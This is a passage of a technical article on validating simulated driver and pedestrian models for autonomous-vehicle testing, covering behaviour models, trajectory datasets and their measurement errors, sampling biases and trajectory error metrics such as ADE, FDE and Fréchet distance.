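# Validating simulated road-user interaction models for autonomous vehicles against recorded trajectories

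## Why safety tests need simulated road users, and how the models work

The developer of an autonomous vehicle (AV) has to show that it is safe before it carries passengers. Developers do much of this work in simulation, where engineers place the AV on a virtual street with simulated road users, which are cars, pedestrians and cyclists that a model of human behaviour controls. If the simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones do, the AV can pass tests that it would fail in traffic. Researchers therefore compare these models with recorded trajectories, which are the measured positions of real road users over time, usually several per second.

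### What road mileage can show

The obvious alternative is to drive the AV on public roads and count its crashes. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far it would have to go. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an AV drives without killing anyone. If R is the probability of completing one mile without a death, and C is the confidence required, the number of miles needed to show that the AV is at least as safe as that benchmark is

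$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that an AV's death rate is no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none when three are expected is about 5%. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover it. Estimating the AV's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 recorded deaths. At the human level of risk, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take about 400 years, and longer if the AV were safer.

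Part of this is out of date. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. So with enough cars, counting crashes works for serious injuries. It is still weak evidence about deaths alone, because even average human drivers would cause only about three over that distance.

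The bigger problem is that this evidence comes only after deployment. Waymo calls its crash record retrospective and judges readiness for the road by separate methods. The miles were also driven by particular software on particular streets. Quartz (2026) reported that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand. A developer with a new or much changed vehicle needs evidence of safety before release. Road tests cannot be repeated exactly, so engineers cannot check whether new software copes better with the same cyclist's swerve. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists road tests' lack of repeatability and control among the main reasons for turning to simulation.

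### Log replay

The simplest way to fill a simulated street is log replay, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements and cannot react. As long as the AV does exactly what the recording vehicle did, the simulation almost perfectly copies the original scene. Suppose the recording vehicle went through a junction at 40 km/h with a van 15 metres behind it, but the AV under test slows to 25 km/h for a pedestrian. The recorded van had no reason to brake, so the replayed van drives into the back of the AV. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards learning-based planning*, which introduced the widely used nuPlan benchmark, that simulation with replayed traffic "quickly diverges" once the AV acts differently from the recording.

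Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens by running four driving systems through 55 recorded scenes, once with replayed traffic and once with cars that followed their recorded route but braked for anything in the way. Of 656 paired runs, 195 ended in a collision that was not the AV's fault under log replay, compared with 9 when traffic reacted. Nearly all of these replay collisions were rear-end collisions, and only 6% of them came after hard braking by the AV, so abrupt stops do not explain most of them.

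The alternative is closed-loop simulation, in which each road user's next move depends on what the others have just done. Some authors also use the term for tests in which the AV steers itself among replayed traffic. One run from a given starting situation is called a rollout. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains its system among reacting road users but tests it with log replay, because log replay gives every system the same, repeatable test, whereas results with reacting road users would depend on both the AV's driving and the quality of the model that drives everyone else.

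The worry is fair, but it applies to log replay too. The 195 phantom crashes are also simulation errors, and reproducing them exactly on every run does not make them correct. Still, reacting road users improve a test only if their reactions are realistic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their reacting traffic matches real driving.

Many simulators use something in between. In nuPlan's reactive mode, cars follow the centre of their lane and choose their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car ahead. The default reacting cars in *Waymax* (2023), a simulator for AV research, keep to their recorded path and use the same formula to adjust their speed. Neither kind of car can swerve. nuPlan still replays pedestrians and cyclists, on the grounds that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard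 to model, so a replayed pedestrian will walk into an AV that has stopped in the way.

### The kinds of model

Car-following rules are the oldest kind of model still in everyday use. They compute a driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is closing. Companion rules handle lane changes. In their survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report that such rules reproduce traffic in the aggregate but have difficulty reproducing the variety of individual drivers. Lu and colleagues call them "overly accommodating", a serious fault when testing whether an AV can cope with people who do not give way.

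Social force models treat a pedestrian as if forces pulled them towards their destination and pushed them away from other people and from walls. They suit open spaces, where nobody keeps to a lane.

Forces work less well when two people each have to guess what the other will do, and game theory handles these cases better. Johora and Müller (2021), in *Modeling Interactions of Multimodal Road Users in Shared Spaces*, simulated streets where cars and pedestrians have equal priority. Their model uses forces for simple encounters and a game for harder ones. The faster party, a car, commits to an action first, and the pedestrian then chooses the best response. If both carry on, each scores −100. If the car carries on and the pedestrian passes behind it, the car scores 2 and the pedestrian 1. If the car slows and the pedestrian carries on, the car scores 0 and the pedestrian 2. With these scores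 alone, the car would always carry on, so they adjust for circumstances such as whether the pedestrian is in a group or how often the driver has already given way. They compared the model with 117 real encounters in Hamburg, but they chose some of the parameters by trial and error and left systematic fitting for later.

Another family of models describes what a person perceives and how the person decides. In a recent example by Li and colleagues, each simulated pedestrian sees the current positions and speeds of nearby vehicles after a reaction delay, but never their future paths. Near the kerb, the probability of stepping out within a short time Δt is 1 − exp(−λΔt), where λ depends on the perceived gap to the nearest threatening vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long the pedestrian has waited, and a few other factors, such as whether there is a marked crossing. Li and colleagues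 estimated these effects from recorded road entries, except for the effect of yielding, which they had to assume because the recordings contained too few examples. On recordings not used for fitting, the model's negative log-likelihood, a measure of prediction error, was 0.13, compared with 0.30 for a model with a constant chance of stepping out.

Neural networks trained on recordings don't need hand-written rules. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, shows a network many recorded situations and what the human did next, then adjusts the network to match the human's choices as closely as possible. In notes from a specialist workshop, *Human behavior modeling in naturalistic driving*, Cornelisse (2025) found the field "quite good" at modelling ordinary driving. Rare, high-stakes situations remained difficult, partly because data are scarce and partly because people respond to danger so differently.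 Cornelisse also saw the divide between hand-built and learned models fading.

### Two formulas

In 2000 Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, set out the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to study motorway jams. A driver at speed v follows a car at distance s, measured bumper to bumper, and closes in on it at speed Δv. The driver's acceleration is

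$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here v₀ is the desired speed, s₀ the minimum gap in standing traffic, and T the time headway, which is the time the driver wants to leave between the two cars. The parameters a (0.73 m/s²) and b (1.67 m/s²) are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable braking rate. The quantity s* is the gap that the driver would like to have at that moment. (The original has one more term in s*, which Treiber and colleagues set to zero.)

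On an empty road s is huge, so the last term in the bracket is close to zero and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. In traffic the last term dominates. Suppose a driver is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 60 metres behind a car doing 15 m/s. With the published values, s₀ and T contribute 34 metres to the desired gap and the closing speed adds another 45. The total of 79 metres exceeds the actual gap, so the driver brakes gently, at about 0.6 m/s². The dependence on closing speed also makes the model accident-free by design, which suits the study of traffic jams but is awkward for studying crashes.

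The social force model is older. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, published it in 1995. In a slightly simplified form, a pedestrian with velocity **v** accelerates according to

$$\frac{d\vec v}{dt} = \frac{v_0\,\vec e-\vec v}{\tau} + \sum_{j} w_j\,A\,e^{-d_j/\sigma}\,\vec n_j + \sum_{k} B\,e^{-d_k/R}\,\vec n_k + \text{random variation}$$

The first term pulls the pedestrian towards a desired velocity, with speed v₀ in the direction **e** of the destination. The relaxation time τ sets how quickly the pedestrian returns to that velocity after a disturbance. The second term adds up the pushes from other people, each directed away from the other person (**n**) and shrinking exponentially with the distance d. The weight w is 1 for people within view and 0.5 for those behind. The third term does the same for walls and obstacles. With the published values, a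 person standing one metre away exerts a push of about 0.25 m/s², which rises to 1.3 m/s² at half a metre. In the original model, a walking person's push reaches further ahead of them than to the side, because people leave room for the next step.

Both models have one group of parameters that sets speed and another that sets the safety distance.

| Model | Sets the speed | Sets the safety distance |
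|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | desired speed v₀ = 120 km/h | minimum gap s₀ = 2 m; time headway T = 1.6 s |
| Social force model | desired speed v₀, on average 1.34 m/s; relaxation time τ = 0.5 s | strength of the push A = 7 m/s²; its range σ = 0.3 m |

The split is not perfectly clean, because desired speed also affects gaps. In steady traffic well below the desired speed v₀, an IDM driver keeps a gap of almost exactly s₀ + vT, whatever v₀ is. At 108 km/h, which is 90% of the desired speed, s₀ + vT is 50 metres but the formula gives a gap of 85 metres, because a driver close to the desired speed has little urge to close up. Similarly, a simulated pedestrian who walks straight at a person standing still stops about 0.3 metres away, where pull and push balance, and that distance depends on both the desired speed and the strength of the push. Someone who measures only gaps can therefore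 mistake a difference in desired speed for a difference in caution.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Three kinds of check apply to a model of this sort, and the IDM on a German motorway can illustrate them all.

Verification means checking whether the computer program correctly implements the model's equations, which doesn't require recordings of real drivers. For example, Treiber and colleagues simulated a car that starts 10 metres behind a queue moving at 40.5 km/h. With the standard parameters, its gap should settle at 20 metres. If a programmer's version settles at 25, the code has a bug.

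Calibration means choosing parameter values so that the model's output fits recorded behaviour. Treiber and colleagues adjusted a single parameter, the time headway T, to match the capacity of each road. For one stretch near Munich they set T to 2.2 seconds, then raised it to 2.5 seconds for the part beyond the point where traffic broke down.

Validation means testing, on data not used for calibration, whether the model is accurate enough for a stated use. Treiber and colleagues fed their simulations only the traffic flow and speed measured at the two ends of each stretch of road, leaving out data from the detectors in between. The simulated jams were qualitatively similar to the real ones. This was a partial test, because they had also used the observed breakdowns to help choose T, and they compared patterns rather than numbers. It gives reasonable support for using the model to study how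 jams form.

AV developers need simulated drivers for a different purpose. Treiber and colleagues gave every driver identical parameters and noted that closer numerical agreement would need different types of driver. Identical drivers can produce a realistic jam even if none of them tailgates, looks away for two seconds or refuses to let the AV merge. An AV has to cope with people who do these things, so its developer needs evidence that each simulated driver or pedestrian behaves like a real person from moment to moment, including when reacting to another vehicle's unexpected move.

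## The recorded trajectories and their errors

The recorded trajectories used as evidence are also estimates. Software calculates each position from video or laser scans, and its errors matter most in measurements of how hard someone braked or how small a gap they accepted.

### From camera to trajectory

Researchers record traffic from tall buildings, from drones or from the sensors of a moving AV. Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, hovered a drone beside German motorways and filmed 420 metres of road at 25 frames a second. Their software lines up every frame with the first one to cancel the drone's drift. In the detection step, a neural network identifies the pixels that belong to vehicles, and the software draws a box around each cluster. Tracking then joins the boxes in successive frames into one path per vehicle by matching those that lie closest together.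 It also fills in the path of a vehicle that disappears for a few frames behind a road sign. Finally, smoothing adjusts each path to fit a simple model of motion, which removes most of the jitter.

A drone films traffic from above, so vehicles cannot hide one another. Drivers rarely notice it, whereas they may mistake a roadside camera for a speed trap. But a drone needs daylight and calm weather, and it records one place for about 20 minutes at a time.

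An AV can record wherever it drives, but only from street level, where a bus may hide a cyclist from its sensors. Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019) point out in *INTERACTION Dataset* that the recording is therefore not guaranteed to include everyone who influenced the other road users. If a driver brakes for the hidden cyclist, the data show a driver braking for no apparent reason.

*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo improves its recordings by reprocessing them after the drive. Because the software doesn't have to run in real time, it can use larger networks, and it can use both earlier and later laser scans to locate a vehicle at a given moment. To check the result, three extra people labelled five stretches of driving by hand. The automatic boxes were about as close to the reference labels as the human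 ones were. This is good evidence about positions, the only thing the check compared.

### The datasets

The oldest set still in common use is NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), which the US Department of Transportation collected to improve traffic simulators. In 2005 the department's contractors filmed two Californian motorways from the tops of nearby towers. Krajewski and colleagues report that the data contain collisions that never happened and physically impossible speeds and accelerations. *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports errors at almost every shockwave (a wave of braking that travels backwards through dense traffic). In one case the tracker gave a vehicle its neighbour's identity after a lane change.

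The drone datasets came partly in response. *The inD Dataset* (Bock, Krajewski and colleagues, 2019) extended the highD method to city junctions, where pedestrians and cyclists are harder to detect because a person standing still covers only about 10 by 10 pixels. Shared spaces, where pedestrians and cars use the same surface with few markings or signs, have their own small datasets. HBS covers a street beside Hamburg's Bergedorf station. *Top-view Trajectories* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2019) introduced DUT, filmed on a university campus in Dalian, China, and CITR, in which members of an Ohio laboratory walked around a moving golf cart as instructed.

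| Dataset | Place and method | Road users | Length | Known error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (motorways) | two sites in California; cameras on towers | 11,749 vehicles | 90 minutes | false collisions, impossible accelerations |
| highD | six motorway sites near Cologne; drone | about 110,000 vehicles | 16.5 hours | typically under 10 cm |
| inD | four junctions without signals in Aachen; drone | 13,599, including pedestrians and cyclists | 10 hours | about 10 cm |
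| INTERACTION | 11 sites in the US, China, Germany and Bulgaria; mostly drone | about 40,000 vehicles | 16.5 hours | boxes "very accurate" |
| Waymo Open Motion | six US cities; AV sensors | 7.6 million tracks of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists | 574 hours, in 20-second clips | close to human labelling |
| Argoverse 2 | six US cities; AV sensors | 13.9 million tracks, including buses and motorcyclists | 763 hours, in 11-second clips | tracking "imperfect" |
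| HBS | one street in Hamburg; camera overhead | 1,115 pedestrians, 338 vehicles, 22 cyclists | 30 minutes | only two positions a second |
| DUT | two places on a campus in Dalian; drone | 1,793 pedestrians, some cars | 28 clips | judged by walking speeds |
| CITR | staged in an Ohio car park; drone | about 340 pedestrian tracks, one golf cart | 38 clips | judged by walking speeds |

The count for inD comes from *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026). Most of the errors in the last column are the dataset creators' estimates. For highD and inD, they are based largely on the size of a pixel on the ground, about 10 cm and 4 cm respectively.

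*FLUID* (2025), which introduces a drone dataset of a junction with traffic lights, notes that earlier datasets rarely included an independent accuracy check, and compares its own trajectories with those of a test car that carried a precise satellite receiver. *VRUD* (2026) describes a similar test in which one vehicle followed another, to check the measured distance between them. In a comparison with hand-marked positions, *Beyond Lanes* (2026) found larger errors along the direction of travel than across it, because the detected length of a vehicle varies from frame to frame. Errors along the direction of travel are worse for safety work because they affect the measured gap to the car ahead.

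### How small position errors become large ones

Datasets usually measure position and calculate speed and acceleration from it. Suppose a dataset gives a car's position ten times a second, and each position is wrong by a random amount with a standard deviation σ of 0.10 metres, independently of the others. The simplest way to get the speed is to subtract one position from the next and divide by the time between them, Δt = 0.1 seconds. Both positions bring an error with them, and the variances of independent errors add up. Acceleration uses three positions and counts the middle one twice, which gives 1² + 2² + 1² = 6 under the square root:

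$$\sigma_v = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}{\Delta t} \approx 1.4\ \text{m/s}, \qquad \sigma_a = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,\sigma}{\Delta t^2} \approx 24\ \text{m/s}^2$$

A speed error of 1.4 m/s equals a normal walking speed, so a pedestrian waiting at the kerb can seem to be setting off. An acceleration error of 24 m/s² is about three times the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) calculates speed from the positions one frame before and one frame after, which halves the speed error to 0.7 m/s. Its formula for acceleration gives the same error of 24 m/s².

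A higher frame rate increases the error in acceleration calculated from recorded positions. For the same position error, the acceleration error is about 150 m/s² at 25 frames a second and about 1 m/s² at HBS's two positions a second. At HBS's rate, however, a one-second swerve is recorded as only two or three points.

Real errors are not fully independent from frame to frame. If the software draws a car 30 cm too long in every frame, the speed is unaffected but the gap to the next car is wrong. The raw NGSIM data nevertheless look much as the calculation suggests. In an early test recording from 2003, Thiemann and colleagues found that two thirds of all accelerations exceeded ±3 m/s², with drivers apparently switching between hard braking and hard acceleration several times a second. In the 2005 recordings, about 10% did.

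### What smoothing repairs and what it erases

Thiemann and colleagues dealt with this by replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights shrink exponentially with distance in time, at a rate set by a smoothing width T. They calculated speeds and accelerations before smoothing them, because smoothing the positions first distorts speeds near the two ends of a trajectory. They smoothed acceleration most because it is the noisiest quantity, using T = 4 seconds, against 1 second for speed and 0.5 seconds for position. They say there is no general rule for choosing these widths. As T increases, noise disappears faster than the real accelerations do, so they looked for the point where the variance stopped falling fast.

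Smoothing removes the false alternation between accelerating and braking, but it also lowers the recorded peak of real emergency braking. A driver who brakes from 58 km/h at 8 m/s² stops in two seconds. With T = 4 seconds, at most about 23% of the weight in the average falls on those two seconds, and the smoothed record shows a peak of 1.9 m/s². That is close to the Intelligent Driver Model's comfortable braking rate, so the emergency stop looks like ordinary driving. A simulated driver who brakes just as hard as the real one will then seem to brake far too hard. One remedy is to add similar noise to the simulated positions and smooth them in the same way before comparing.

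Averaging over later frames also makes braking appear to start earlier than it did. If a driver brakes for a traffic light whose timing is known exactly, the reaction time computed from the smoothed trajectory is too short.

The Kalman-type filters behind most drone datasets work differently but have a similar weakness. They predict each position from a motion model, then correct the prediction with the measurement. Yang and colleagues used a constant-velocity model for pedestrians in DUT and CITR, so the filter initially treats a sudden stop as probable noise. How much of the stop remains in the trajectory depends on the weight the filter gives the measurements. Smoothing cannot repair a swapped identity or recover a vehicle that the detector missed altogether.

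### Checking the Waymo data against Phoenix

Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, tested how much trajectory errors matter in this widely used dataset. They had reason to doubt the data because Waymo's processing smooths every trajectory, its 20-second clips cut off longer histories, and the released clips are the same 103,354 that came out in 2021.

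For comparison, the team made its own recordings in January 2023, using a helicopter with an 8K camera to follow driverless robotaxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler, Arizona. To measure the errors in these recordings, the team marked 40 points along a 2.2-kilometre stretch of road, went through the video by hand to find when vehicles passed them, and compared 60 of the resulting distances with those from the tracking software. Along the road, the software's error averaged 0.28 metres with a standard deviation of 1.08 metres. This implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 metres for the gap between two vehicles, which is large, but the team could correct for it.

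In the correction, called simulation-extrapolation, the researchers add noise of the measured kind to the data, first one dose and then two, and see how the result changes. They then extend the curve back to the point of no noise. Suppose two braking episodes differ by 1.0, and the difference grows to 1.3 with one added dose of noise and 1.7 with two. The quadratic curve through these three points gives a difference of 0.8 at zero noise.

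The team used dynamic time warping to measure how much two episodes differ. This method stretches or compresses the timing of one episode to match the other as closely as possible, so two drivers who brake the same way half a second apart count as similar. For car-following, the team compared the gap, the relative speed and the follower's speed. If Phoenix episodes differ from Waymo episodes more than Waymo episodes differ from one another, the Waymo data do not cover the behaviour seen in Phoenix.

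| Situation | Phoenix cases | Waymo cases | Difference between the datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting at a signal, human behind human | 110 | 1,788 | not significant (p = 0.125) |
| Starting at a signal, human behind robotaxi | 10 | 73 | not significant (p = 0.172) |
| Starting at a signal, robotaxi behind human | 7 | 169 | significant (p < 0.001) |
| Slowing to a stop behind another vehicle | 38 | 775 | significant (p < 0.0001) |
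| Robotaxi changing lanes | 13 | 200 | significant (p = 0.0086) |

Zhang and colleagues timed the interval between one vehicle setting off at a signal and the next, reading the Phoenix times off the video by hand. Robotaxis in Phoenix followed the car ahead after about 2 seconds, less than the lowest value in the Waymo data. For human drivers, they compared Waymo's figures with traffic-camera measurements from three American intersections, published in 2005. The Waymo intervals were longer at every place in the queue, with 2.89 seconds against 2.31 for the second car and 2.21 against 1.86 for the sixth.

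In the car-following test, the team also counted how often the Waymo vehicles moved from each combination of gap, speed and relative speed to the next, and used these counts to calculate how probable the Phoenix episodes were. The average probability per step was 0.63, against 0.75 for Waymo's own episodes, and 5 of the 38 Phoenix episodes were very improbable. The datasets also differed in the time-warping comparison, by more than in any of 5,000 random reshufflings of the data.

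Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Waymo data contain too few short headways and abrupt decelerations, and that models calibrated only on them may underestimate the variability and risk of real driving. They caution that the study cannot show that smoothing caused the shortage, because the recordings differ in year, city, sensors and robotaxi software.

The p-values also overstate the strength of the evidence. The car-following test shuffles about 329,000 distances as if they were independent, but they come from 38 Phoenix episodes and 775 Waymo episodes. The correction uses the error in average speed, mostly over tens of seconds, and speed at a single instant is probably noisier. If so, the correction was too small, and some of the remaining difference may be noise in the Phoenix data.

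For simulated human drivers, the results at signals matter most, because the other two tests were meant to compare the robotaxis' own driving. At signals, Waymo's human drivers start more slowly than the drivers in the older measurements, but they don't differ significantly from the ones in Phoenix. It is sensible to check short gaps and hard braking against a second source before relying on Waymo's figures for either.

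### Picking out conflicts

Most traffic is uneventful, so researchers select the parts where people have to react to one another. Ettinger and colleagues queried a far larger collection of driving than they released, looking for events such as merges, unprotected turns, high accelerations and two road users crossing paths within a given time. In *Argoverse 2*, Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023) scored each track for "interestingness", based on features such as unusual movement and complicated surroundings, and kept the high-scoring tracks.

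Zhan and colleagues chose to film difficult junctions at rush hour, so their sample was already selective before filming began. They counted two cars as interacting if the times they would take to reach the point where their paths meet ever came within three seconds of each other. For example, a car 20 metres from that point at 10 m/s needs 2 seconds and one 30 metres away at 7.5 m/s needs 4, so the pair counts. They found 13,375 such pairs.

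Researchers pick shared-space scenes by hand. *On the Generalizability of Motion Models for Road Users* (Johora, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses 103 scenes from HBS (involving 206 of its 1,115 pedestrians), 30 from DUT and 26 from CITR.

Selecting recordings for their conflicts biases the comparison with a simulation, because the recordings do not show how often conflicts normally occur. The 574 hours of Waymo data were selected this way, so a model that produces conflicts as often as these recordings contain them would make a normal street much too dangerous. The highD and inD recordings include everyone who passed under the drone, so they are better for checking frequency. But they are short, and recorded crashes are scarce in every dataset. Even Zhan and colleagues, who looked for dangerous interactions, report one slight collision.

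A less obvious bias comes from choosing cases by how they ended. Suppose 100 drivers approach a junction in the same way, and 20 of them end up very close to another car while the other 80 brake early. A researcher keeps the 20 close cases and reruns them from the start with a perfect model of these drivers. The model brakes early 80% of the time, as the real drivers did, so only about 4 of the 20 reruns end up close, which makes the model look too cautious.

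Johora and colleagues define road users as being in conflict if they risk colliding should their movements stay unchanged, so a driver who brakes early still belongs in the sample. However, picking scenes by hand can leave out such encounters, because people notice close calls more readily than encounters that were resolved early. It is safer to apply a written rule at the start of each encounter, in the same way for recorded and simulated traffic.

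### Splitting the data by time and by site

Researchers usually set some of the recordings aside for validation. Wilson and colleagues split their clips at random, with 80% for training and the rest for tuning and testing. They cut the 11-second clips from 30-second logs, so one log can supply two clips of the same cars. Unless both clips go into the same set, a model can be tested partly on drivers it was trained or tuned on.

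Splitting by time solves that problem. *Polar Collision Grids* (2023), a paper on predicting pedestrian movement in shared space, follows earlier work on HBS by testing on the first 10 minutes of the video and training on the rest. But both parts show the same street on the same occasion. *A discrete choice model for solving conflict situations between pedestrians and vehicles* (2017) describes the street as a 63-metre crossing zone with a 20 km/h limit, where cars have priority but drivers often give way out of courtesy. A model can learn these habits, score well on the first 10 minutes, and fail on a street where drivers insist on their priority. Johora and colleagues found that people in DUT kept smaller distances from one another than people in HBS or CITR.

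Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, trained a model of human drivers at one American junction from the INTERACTION set and tested it at another. Their score measures how far the simulated range of behaviour lies from the recorded one, with zero for a perfect match. For the speed at which two cars were closing when they finished adjusting to each other, the score was 0.028 for a model trained at the test junction and 0.124 for the one trained elsewhere. For time to collision at the same moment (the time until the two cars would collide if both kept their speed and direction), it rose from 0.025 to 0.047. A short round of extra training at the new junction removed most of the increase in the closing-speed score but little of the increase in the time-to-collision score.

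Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that their model generalises well, since it still beat a rival system trained at the test junction. That is fair as a comparison of models, but on all five measures their model scored worse when trained elsewhere than when trained at the test junction, by a factor of 1.2 to 4.4. Both junctions were also in the same country.

inD has four sites, so a researcher can fit the model on three, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each site has been used for testing. HBS has only one site, so testing at another site requires another dataset, such as DUT. The test recordings should also be more recent than the ones used for fitting, because traffic changes. The Waymo clips date from before 2021, when far fewer of the cars around a human driver were robotaxis.

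## Measuring errors in position and speed

To compare a model with a recording, researchers usually start one simulated road user where a real one started and let the model move it while all other road users follow their recorded trajectories (log replay). The measures below describe the difference between the simulated and recorded trajectories of that road user. Some measure differences in path, some in timing, and some in both.

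### Distance at the same moment

The most common measures are the average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE). If the two trajectories have k positions each, recorded at the same moments, then

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|\vec p_i^{\,\text{sim}}-\vec p_i^{\,\text{rec}}\right|, \qquad \text{FDE} = \left|\vec p_k^{\,\text{sim}}-\vec p_k^{\,\text{rec}}\right|$$

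Average displacement error (ADE) is the average distance between the simulated and the real person, and final displacement error (FDE) is the distance between them at the end of the trajectory. Both combine errors in path and timing, so a pedestrian who takes the right path too late can score as badly as one who leaves on time but veers off to the side. The measures come from trajectory prediction research, where they are still standard. *A Pedestrian-Vehicle Interaction Benchmark and Annotation Framework for Unstructured Scenes* (2026), for example, uses exactly these two.

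An average displacement error (ADE) of 0.5 metres over many pedestrians can mean that every prediction was off by 0.5 metres, or that nine in ten were exact and the tenth was off by 5 metres. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* therefore also reports how many errors exceed a threshold and by how much.

Recorded encounters differ in length, and errors tend to grow with time. Yang, Johora and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-Goal Social Force Model for Collective Pedestrian Motion Under Vehicle Influence*, scale the error to a standard length:

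$$\text{aADE} = \frac{k_0}{k}\,\text{ADE}, \qquad \text{aFDE} = \frac{k_0}{k}\,\text{FDE}$$

Here k₀ is a fixed number of steps, set to 10 half-second steps, or 5 seconds. The adjustment is correct only if the error grows in proportion to time.

Johora and colleagues add speed deviation, the average difference between simulated and recorded speed:

$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|v_i^{\text{sim}}-v_i^{\text{rec}}\right|$$

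Speed deviation measures only timing, so a simulated pedestrian who walks in the wrong direction at the right speed scores zero. It helps to explain large position errors. Johora and colleagues, for example, found larger position errors for their simulated cars than for their pedestrians, and attributed this partly to differences in speed. They also scale speed deviation by k₀/k, which is hard to justify because a difference in speed need not grow over time.

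### Distance between paths

The Fréchet distance ignores timing. Imagine that one person walks along the simulated path and another along the recorded one, holding the two ends of a leash. Each may slow down or stop, but neither may walk backwards. The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that lets both reach the end:

$$F = \min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \max_{0\le s\le 1}\left|\vec p^{\,\text{sim}}(\alpha(s))-\vec p^{\,\text{rec}}(\beta(s))\right|$$

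The functions α and β describe how each person moves along their path as s runs from 0 to 1. The worst moment determines the result, so a single stray position in the recording can give a poor score to an otherwise perfect match.

Dynamic time warping, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare braking episodes, adds up the distances instead of taking the largest. *Computing Similarity between a Pair of Trajectories* (2013) describes it as minimising the average length of the leash where Fréchet minimises the maximum. It works on lists of positions and looks for the matching W, in order from start to finish, with the smallest total distance:

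$$\text{DTW} = \min_{W}\sum_{(i,j)\in W}\left|\vec p_i^{\,\text{sim}}-\vec p_j^{\,\text{rec}}\right|$$

Dynamic time warping can match one point to several consecutive points on the other trajectory, so the two trajectories can have different numbers of points (*Spatio-Temporal Trajectory Similarity Measures*, 2023). Applied to positions, it mostly measures differences between the paths. Timing still has some influence, because a person who pauses adds many points at one spot, and the distances for all of them count towards the total.

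### A worked example

A real pedestrian walks straight across a 12-metre space at 1.2 m/s, and the simulated one walks the same line at 1.5 m/s. The simulated pedestrian arrives after 8 seconds, when the real one has covered 9.6 metres.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ADE over 8 seconds | path and timing | 1.2 m |
| FDE at 8 seconds | path and timing, at one moment | 2.4 m |
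| aADE, scaled to 5 seconds | path and timing | 0.75 m |
| Speed deviation | timing | 0.3 m/s |
| Fréchet distance, complete paths | path | 0 m |
| Dynamic time warping, complete paths | mostly path | 0.17 m per matched pair |

The average displacement error (ADE) of 1.2 metres is an average over continuous time. Calculated from positions sampled every half-second, excluding the shared starting point, it is 1.28 metres. Sampling also makes the time-warping result greater than zero, because the recorded points are 0.6 metres apart and the simulated points 0.75 metres apart, so most points have no exact match.

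The Fréchet distance is zero only for the complete paths. If the researcher cuts both trajectories at 8 seconds, the recorded path is 2.4 metres shorter and the Fréchet distance is 2.4 metres, because cutting them at the same moment makes the distance depend on timing again.

Whether an error measure should include timing depends on what the simulation is for. For an urban planner deciding how wide to build a pavement, comparing paths may be enough. In an AV test, a simulated pedestrian who arrives two seconds early can end up in front of the car instead of behind it.

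Larter, Queiroz and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Pedestrian Behavior Model to Generate Realistic Human Behavior*, compared their model with a crude baseline for 198 pedestrians at a junction in Ontario. The baseline moved each pedestrian at a constant pace along straight lines between a few hand-picked points on the map. It had a slightly better Fréchet distance than the model, 2.90 metres against 3.04, but the average distance between simulated and recorded positions at the same moment was 5.45 metres for the baseline and 2.23 for the model. Pedestrians in the baseline never wait for a green light, and the Fréchet distance does not measure this difference in timing.

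### How an average rewards behaviour nobody shows

Suppose half of the pedestrians at a crossing cross at 1.2 m/s when a car approaches and half wait at the kerb, and nothing in the recording beforehand indicates which they will do. In a perfect model, the simulated pedestrian would cross in half of the rollouts and wait in the other half. Over 5 seconds, it would match the real pedestrian half the time. The rest of the time the two would end up 6 metres apart, with an average displacement error (ADE) of 3 metres, so the model's expected ADE is 1.5 metres.

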